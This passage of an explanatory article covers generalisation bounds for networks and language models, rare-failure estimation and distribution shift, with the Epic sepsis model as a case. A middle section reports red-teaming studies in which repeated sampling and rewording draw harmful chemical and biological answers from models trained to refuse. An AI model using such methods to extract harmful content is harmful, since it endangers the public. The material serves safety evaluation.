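A test on fresh examples gives a much tighter limit. If the developers finish the network before anyone draws the test cases, the list contains only one function, so P(h) = 1 and log 1/P(h) is zero. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.0/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points above the measured test error, however many parameters the network has. For 50,000 training examples to give an equally small margin, the file would have to be about 17 bits long.

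The formula also gives the wider margin needed when a developer uses a test set more than once. Suppose she tests 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best. With a weight of 1/1,000 for each network, the margin grows to 2.2 points. This calculation requires a list of networks drawn up in advance, so it no longer applies if she goes on to adjust her networks in response to the test results.

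The test is clearly the better way to find out the risk of one network. The calculated bound adds a reason why the risk is low, which a good test result doesn't give. A function this compressible would be unlikely to fit so many examples by luck.

### Which language models the bounds cover

Language models make the calculation harder. Their files are enormous, and the tokens in a text depend on one another. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the actual next token, also has no upper limit, because that probability can be close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first useful bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document, rather than each token, as one example, because documents can be drawn independently. They limited the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a small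 share α of uniform guessing, so that each of the V possible tokens has a probability of at least α/V. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on a token is at most log₂(50,000/0.1), or about 18.9 bits.

Reducing the file size took more work. The team trained a 124-million-parameter network of GPT-2's design so that a short list of numbers completely determines it. The list sets the entries of some small matrices, whose products shift the network's random starting weights. The starting weights take up almost no storage, because a computer can regenerate them from a single seed.

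For documents from the same source as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens, the resulting model picks the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. Its loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing, so it gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, at least eleven times the probability that a uniform guess would. When the team shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on wrong tokens became vacuous, which shows that the bound depends on structure in the text.

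This guarantee is real, but it covers a poor model that often wrote ungrammatical sentences. When the same design was trained in the ordinary way, its loss on held-out text was only 4.35 bits, far below its bound of 70.76 bits.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the calculation to models in practical use by counting tokens instead of documents. At each token, the model's actual loss can differ from its expected loss given the preceding text. These differences are zero on average whatever came before, so over a long text they cancel much as independent errors do. Azuma's inequality makes this precise, and n in the calculation becomes the number of tokens.

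With that many examples, the team could use much larger files. They took LLaMA2 models that other researchers had compressed to two bits per weight after normal training, and evaluated them on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Data | Wrong next token, at most | Loss per token, at most | Loss when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | OpenWebText, by document | 96.41% | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits |
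| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, compressed after training | OpenWebText, by token | 74.82% | 7.61 bits | 15.62 bits |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters, 2 bits per weight | Amber, by token | 47.50% | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters, 2 bits per weight | Amber, by token | 58.26% | 6.39 bits | 14.97 bits |

The largest model has a looser limit on its error than the smallest LLaMA2, which has 7 billion parameters, because its file is ten times as big. At two bits per weight, the file takes up about 140 billion bits, which puts the limit roughly 20 percentage points above the model's error on the data. For the smallest model, the gap is about 6 points.

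A table of word frequencies would also beat guessing, so Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training text. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. GPT-2's guarantee therefore reflects more than common pairs of words.

The token-level bound applies only to contexts in the sampled text. It limits the model's average loss if the source generated each next token afresh while those contexts stayed fixed. A user's question is nearly always a new context, which the bound does not cover. The team argue that the average loss on resampled tokens is still informative because most contexts allow many continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this loss had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, but this is weak support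 because larger models do better on almost any measure. The guarantee is more relevant when the contexts in use can be the ones in the data. Antibody designers, for example, often start from a known sequence and ask a model which amino acid to change.

Larger models usually predict better, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tried to derive this from a bound. They assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. Their limit on the token-level gap depends mainly on the number of bits stored per training token, converted to natural units:

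C ≈ (parameters / tokens) × (bits per parameter) × log 2.

Their inequality accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, so its largest term grows with C, whereas the earlier bound grew with √C. In their example, with three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, C is about one ninth. The main term, C log V, contributes 1.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the mixing with uniform guesses about 0.5, and the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from compression about 0.1 combined. Together these terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, while uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.

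They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, an openly documented family, compressed to four bits per parameter. They left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. The total bound fell as the models grew, but the guaranteed gap shrinks only a little, because its two biggest contributions stay constant when the bits per parameter and tokens per parameter are fixed.

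The argument that the gap shrinks steadily relies on a second way of measuring how much information a model has stored. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network to encode the next piece of text, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it, which keeps their networks identical. The total message length is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text when encoded with the finished network gives an estimate of the information the network has absorbed. In the Pythia models, this information grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, more slowly than the data. At the sizes tested, this method gives looser limits than simply counting bits, and Finzi and colleagues expect it to give tighter ones only somewhere above 20 billion parameters. The "provably" in the paper's title therefore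 depends partly on the measured growth trend continuing in larger models.

All these guarantees bound the next-token loss of a compressed or slightly altered model. None of them bounds how often a complete answer is false or dangerous.

### Bounds for one trained network at a time

Storing a network exactly is wasteful if many slightly different networks behave in the same way. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the weight of a single function f with the weight of its whole neighbourhood. They call

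log 1/π(B(f, ε))

the pointwise dimension of f, where π is a probability distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data, and B(f, ε) contains every function within a distance ε of f, measured by differences in loss. Up to constants and a small confidence term, the generalisation gap is then at most ε plus the square root of this quantity divided by n. A larger ε makes the neighbourhood easier to hit but the approximation cruder, and the bound uses whichever ε gives the best balance for the network in question.

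For fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, they derive a more concrete version. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

√[ (1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) × r_l ].

Here d_l is the width of layer l, and r_l is the effective dimension of the features entering it, meaning the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. In one network trained on handwritten digits, features with 4,096 coordinates had an effective dimension of 22. A layer that maps 4,096 units to 4,096 then contributes about 180,000, although it has nearly 17 million weights.

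The result has two forms. The first needs no special condition on the spectrum, the list of how strongly features vary in different directions, but it uses the average strength of the features over the entire source, which nobody knows. The second uses only the training sample, but the sample must represent the source in two respects. In directions where the sample's features vary appreciably, the source's features must not vary much more strongly. In all other directions, the source's features must stay below the level of detail that the bound ignores. Both requirements must hold in every layer, at every scale, and for all weights within the permitted range. Li and Xu say that deriving them from simpler properties of the features is an open problem.

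The measurements do not yet give a usable limit. The widest digit network had a complexity of 48 million and was trained on 60,000 images. The square root of that ratio is about 28, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The actual gap between training and test error was 2.1 percentage points.

The measure works better for comparing networks. It fell from 64 million to 48 million as the digit networks grew wider, while a standard estimate of their VC dimension rose more than twentyfold. The actual gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear trend. Among image networks called ResNets, the deepest had both a lower complexity and a smaller gap than the shallowest, but the theorem covers only fully connected networks, which ResNets are not.

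### What a clean record can show

Even a tight limit on average error leaves room for rare disasters. Suppose a network makes no serious error in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

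p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, ten thousand independent tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much higher limit of 1.2% because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including those near one half, where chance has the most effect. But at a failure rate of 0.03%, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail about 300 times daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developers would need three million independent tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

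Testing for rare failures quickly becomes impractical, as road testing shows. In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives this distance as 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover it.

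Estimating the actual death rate takes even longer. With k deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, three million miles without one would show that driverless cars are no worse at avoiding it. But a low rate of minor crashes does not establish a low rate of deaths, because driverless cars may fail in different ways from people, and their few crashes may be unusually severe. Also, an updated network is strictly a different function, so miles driven before a software update count only if there is a separate reason to believe that the update did no harm.

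### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong, not how close the system came to failing. An engineer planning flood defences does better by studying the highest river levels on record, even if the river has never flooded. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A model's answers involve random choices, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one the next time. Each query therefore has its own probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if no tester has seen it happen.

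Jones and colleagues estimate p for every query in a test set and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima, the highest scores follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. They assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

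Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has p = 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. If the pattern continues, −log p will be 5.18 for the worst query in 10,000 and 3.89 for the worst in 100,000, which gives p = 0.56% and p = 2.1%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore be used to forecast the worst of 100,000.

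To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several of Anthropic's Claude models with them. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

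A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but that margin is wide for deciding whether to release a model. The misses could also be large, averaging 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, the team repeatedly sampled complete answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce harmful information more than half the time.

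The total risk can be high even if each query is nearly safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Measuring such small probabilities by sampling directly from a model takes a great many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version once in 20, each harmful answer counts, on average, as 1/500 of an answer. Five hundred answers from the altered version would include about 25 harmful ones, which is enough for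 an estimate, but 500 from the original would probably include none. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Other researchers try to calculate such probabilities from the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also show how little one answer per query reveals. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse them. When it always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A second model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes matter. If every answer were harmless but the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would still be counted as having received a harmful answer.

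The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that the worst queries in the test belong to the same tail as the worst queries in use. Suppose one query in a million sets off a kind of failure that is absent from the test. The ten highest scores then show no sign of it, and the straight line fitted to them does not account for it. The rule of three remains correct in that case because it does not depend on the shape of the tail, but it can only exclude failure rates above 3/n.

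Both methods also need test queries that come from the same source as later queries. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test has to sample the wordings people will use as well as the topics. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people seeking a harmful answer may change their queries when the model refuses, but their experiments did not include this behaviour.

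## When does the fit hold for inputs from a different source?

A bound or test based only on the training source μ does not limit the risk on inputs from a new source ν. To limit that risk, we also need to know how ν differs from μ.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a hospital trains a network to estimate whether a patient has influenza from the patient's age, temperature and symptoms. The hospital then opens a ward for the elderly. The network receives more records of 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with a given temperature and set of symptoms is as likely to have influenza as before. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

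In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. This happens in a winter epidemic if influenza becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Suppose 80% of influenza patients have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. In autumn, when 10% of all patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. In winter, when 40% have it, the probability is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. A network trained in autumn will still give 47%. The hospital can correct this if it knows the new share of influenza patients. The odds of influenza among all patients have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the hospital multiplies the network's odds by six.

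In concept shift, the relation between records and answers, P(y | x), changes. The hospital might start diagnosing influenza by laboratory test instead of by symptoms, so that the same record has a different right answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift as any change in P(y | x) and includes new classes, as when a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. The epidemic would also count under this broad definition, since it raised P(y | x) from 47% to 84%.

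Real changes usually combine all three. The distinction is still useful because it shows what a hospital can detect without knowing the right answers. An increase in elderly patients is visible in the records themselves. But if a new definition of the disease leaves the records unchanged, the hospital can't detect it from unlabelled records, however many it collects.

### A bound on the error under the new source

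Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit for yes-or-no questions. For every function h in the class H that the learner chooses from,

R_ν(h) ≤ R_μ(h) + ½ d(μ, ν) + λ.

R_μ(h) and R_ν(h) are the error rates of h under the old source μ and the new source ν. Any two functions in H disagree at some rate under μ and at some rate under ν, and the distance d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any function in H achieves, and h* is the function that achieves it.

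The proof has three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two functions disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new inputs.
2. By the definition of the distance, h and h* disagree on new inputs at most ½ d more often than on old ones.
3. When they disagree on an old input, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement on old inputs is therefore at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

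Adding these together gives the old error of h, half the distance, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

If a network has an error rate of 0.02 at the old hospital, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, its error rate at the new hospital is at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error rate may still be 0.02 or lower.

We can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For this bound, the classifier must mark exactly the inputs on which some two functions in H disagree. If the best such classifier mistakes a fraction a of the old inputs for new ones and a fraction b of the new inputs for old ones, the estimated distance is 2(1 − a − b). With a and b both at 45%, half the distance is 0.10, as in the example. If the classifier makes no errors, half the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

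Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes of classifiers. In practice people use the best one they can train, and a badly trained classifier makes the sources look more alike than they are. The same pair of sources can also be close for one class and far apart for another. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows two intermingled samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a more flexible one separates fairly well.

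A flexible class also needs far more data to estimate the distance reliably. With a million unlabelled inputs from each source and a 5% chance of failure, the correction for sampling adds 7 percentage points to the bound if the VC dimension of H is 10. If the VC dimension is a million, which large networks easily exceed, the correction is over 2,000 points. So for large networks, the bound is mainly useful for explaining what low error on the new source depends on.

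The other obstacle is λ, which depends on the right answers under ν and so cannot be measured from unlabelled inputs. Redko and colleagues find a similar term in most of the bounds they survey, and say that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new source.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Any proof of this kind needs such assumptions. Suppose 20% of the new hospital's patients are children, and the old hospital treated only adults. The labelled records of adults and the unlabelled records from the new hospital could be identical whether all of these children have influenza or none do.

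A learner does the same thing with these data in both worlds. If its network diagnoses influenza in a quarter of the children, the network is wrong about 15% of all new patients in world A and 5% in world B. The two error rates always add up to 20%, so every network has an error rate of at least 10% in at least one of the worlds. Neither more records of adults nor a larger network would lower this minimum.

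In each world, one fixed rule assigns the answers at both hospitals, so this is pure covariate shift. If H contains a function that gives the right answer for every adult and child in world A, and another that does so in world B, then λ is zero in both worlds. But half the distance is at least 0.20, because these two functions give different answers for every child and the same answer for every adult.

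Ben-David, Lu and colleagues turned such reasoning into general theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They proved that when a learner has labelled data from the old source and unlabelled data from the new one, covariate shift and a small λ are not enough to guarantee success, and neither are covariate shift and a small distance.

Learning can fail even when the distance is zero. Let H contain only two functions, "influenza for everybody" and "influenza for nobody". They disagree about every patient at every hospital, so the distance between any two hospitals is zero. Suppose all adults and no children have influenza, and the old hospital treats only adults while the new one treats only children. The rule relating patients to diagnoses is the same at both hospitals, but "influenza for everybody" is right about every patient at the old hospital and wrong about every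 patient at the new one, and λ is 1.

A common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples so that kinds of input more common in the new source count for more. The same 2010 work showed that this is not reliable either. For some pairs of tasks, reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other, even though the learner cannot tell the two tasks apart from the data it receives.

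*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that, under covariate shift, guarantees require either strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large samples, even if the old source covers everything the new one can produce. For example, suppose there are a trillion possible records, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, in no pattern that the learner knows. The old hospital's patients come evenly from all of them, while the new hospital's come only from the yes half or only from the no half. The same answer is therefore right for every new patient, but to find out which answer it is, the learner needs a new record that exactly matches a labelled old one. With 10,000 records from each hospital, the expected number of matches is 0.0001. It takes about a million from each to expect one match.

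Like the no-free-lunch theorems, these results rule out only guarantees that assume no pattern in the data.

Testing the network on labelled cases from the new source is a much more direct remedy. If a hospital checks a finished network on 1,000 of its own labelled cases, the calculation for held-out tests puts an upper limit on the true error rate 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. This limit holds for any kind of shift, as long as later patients come from the same source as the 1,000 cases.

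New labels can also be used for training. Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a weighted average of the errors on old and new labelled examples. The best weights depend on the distance between the sources and the amount of data from each. With ample unlabelled data, and ignoring constants and logarithms, discarding the old data gives the lowest bound once the number of new labelled examples exceeds the VC dimension divided by (½ d + λ)². That is about 600 examples for a VC dimension of 10 and the values in the earlier example.

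### Learners that may refuse

In the two-world example, the learner could have noticed the children before anyone labelled their records. It could then have refused to provide a network instead of guessing. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) made refusal part of the definition of learning. Their learner receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled inputs from the new one, then either refuses, or accepts and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, the classifier's error under the new source must be low. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it must accept.

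One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of input variables and of their products, such as age times temperature. The learner makes no predictions if the moments of the new inputs differ noticeably from those of the old source. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and its average depends only on moments. So if enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the old inputs also nearly agree on the new ones. The method works for functions, such as small decision trees, that lie between two polynomials whose values are close on average.

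Klivans and colleagues assume a convenient distribution for the training inputs, such as a bell curve in every direction, but assume nothing about the new inputs. Even then, certifying a classifier can be much harder than learning one. When each input has d coordinates, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d steps for some classes of function, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on accuracy. For the same classes, any learner that meets the two conditions needs a number of steps exponential in d. With 100 coordinates, the exponents are on the order of 10 and 100.

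Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first provably efficient learners of this kind for neural networks. Their networks return a number instead of a class, and they measure error as the square root of the average squared error. When their learner accepts, its error under the new source is at most

(lowest error of any network in the class under the old source) + λ + ε,

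where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The running time depends heavily on the type of network. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped curve in place of ReLU, it grows only as a polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/ε. For a single ReLU unit, it grows like 2^(1/ε), which is manageable for a tolerance of 0.1 but hopeless for 0.01. For deeper networks built from general units whose outputs cannot change too steeply, the exponent is about k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of weight layers. A network with two hidden layers, 100 units in the first and a tolerance of 0.1 has an exponent of about 40,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

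These running times apply when the training inputs are bounded and no polynomial of them takes extreme values too often. The labels must not be too extreme under either source, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such condition on the labels is unavoidable. They also assume that the network's parameters are bounded. Their learner fits a polynomial in a transformed space, rather than training a network by gradient descent, and guarantees that this function does nearly as well as the best network in the class. A company therefore could not use the method to certify an image network or chatbot it had already trained.

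The guarantee also still contains λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an error of that order. Suppose the hospital redefines influenza in a way that reverses 30% of the answers but leaves the patients' records unchanged. Because the records are unchanged, the learner must accept. Any single function's errors under the two definitions add up to at least 30%, so λ is at least 0.30 and the guarantee is nearly worthless. Testable learning therefore protects against new kinds of input, at least for small networks, but not against changes to the correct answers for familiar inputs. The learner may also refuse after a harmless change.

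### How networks score on shifted tests

Because theory guarantees so little for large networks, researchers measure how well the networks do on data from other sources. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. But the networks that scored best on the old set also scored best on the new one, so the progress made over years of competition on the old set carried over to new images.

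Part of the fall occurred because the new images came from a somewhat different source, despite the collectors' careful attempt to use the same one. The collectors had matched the new images to the old by how often people agreed that an image showed its class, but had estimated this from a limited number of judgements. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) calculated that errors in these estimates had made the new images harder than intended. After their correction, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

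Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted the accuracy of many networks on an ordinary test against their accuracy on a test with inputs from a different source. For several pairs of tests, the points lay close to a straight line once the axes were suitably scaled. Where such a line exists, the network that is most accurate on the old source is usually also the most accurate on the new one, although its accuracy there may be far lower. The pattern was weak or absent for some changes of source, including one between tissue slides from different hospitals.

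CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, was a more encouraging early exception. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, but on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%. This agrees with Hasson and colleagues' advice to widen the training data, since images that were new to the standard network may have resembled many of CLIP's examples.

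In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported other exceptions, in which networks that did better on the original source did worse on the shifted one. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because those studies compared networks that were too similar. In such cases, a developer who always keeps the network with the highest test score on the original source would choose a worse one for the new source.

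If accuracy on the old source does not predict accuracy on the new one, developers may be able to estimate it from unlabelled new inputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for this on 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets, measuring how well each method ranked the networks by accuracy. Most methods did well when the shift consisted of artificial corruptions such as blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

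One of the better methods uses how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. It scored 0.996 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. On tissue slides from different hospitals it scored −0.637, so it tended to rank the worse networks above the better ones. All ten methods had trouble with groups of people for whom a misleading pattern in the training data did not hold. In one collection of portraits, most blond people were women, and networks confidently classified blond men as not blond. Methods that treat confidence as a sign of accuracy fail in such cases.

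Developers often test a language model on one dataset from a different source than its training data, and take a good score as evidence that it will do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family, trained on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

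| Test | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT-30B would seem to have learned the task if it were tested only on MNLI, and to have learned nothing if it were tested only on PAWS. The comparison between the two models also depends on the test. Their scores on SNLI and MNLI are within two points of each other, but OPT-30B is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS.

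Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether scores on different shifted tests rise and fall together during training. Scores on all tests tend to rise as a model gets better at its training task, so the team predicted each shifted score from the ordinary score at the same point in training. They then correlated the prediction errors between pairs of tests. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no clear trend by model size or training dataset.

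The accuracies in the table are better evidence than the correlations. OPT-30B scored close to chance on three of the tests, and changes in a score near 50% are largely noise, which would weaken any correlation. The study also covers only one task, with 128 training examples and models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the team could not establish whether the test data had appeared in the models' earlier training. But OPT-30B is still a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the assumption that a good score on one shifted test implies good scores on others.

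### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. It was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. This is much simpler than a deep network, but the adaptation bound and the two-world argument apply to both.

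In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the team used only the scores from before sepsis began.

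The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from patients without it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the team examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Doctors had recognised many of the 843 themselves, and the model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

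Part of the drop in AUC comes from concept shift rather than a change in the patients. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset by when doctors began treatment, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the same record could count as sepsis under one definition and not the other. Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expects customers to do before using it. Tuning the threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms but could not raise the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

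Some of the model's inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, also reflected what doctors already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did no better than chance at the same hospital when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. A model that depends on doctors' orders will look accurate wherever doctors act early, and it can lose that accuracy at a hospital where doctors order tests and drugs differently.

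Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training brings the model's training examples and later inputs much closer to a single source, but only until the hospital's patients, record-keeping or treatment habits change.

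## What decides how a network behaves where its data are silent?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a small neural network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned to match his steering to the camera's view of the road, and then let it drive alone. This worked until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. According to the 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the cause only after testing the network on many different images. It had been using the grass along the roadsides to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass along its sides.

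On the roads where Pomerleau trained the network, the grass and the road ran in the same direction, so steering by either would have matched his driving. The examples therefore did not determine how to steer at a bridge, and the steering angle there depended on the network's inductive bias and on accidents of its training.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data, design and settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the training source. To check whether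 these networks also behave alike elsewhere, the paper uses stress tests, sets of inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and ran its final training on ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. The stress tests included severely degraded versions of the ordinary test images and ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation among the copies in percentage points.

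| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
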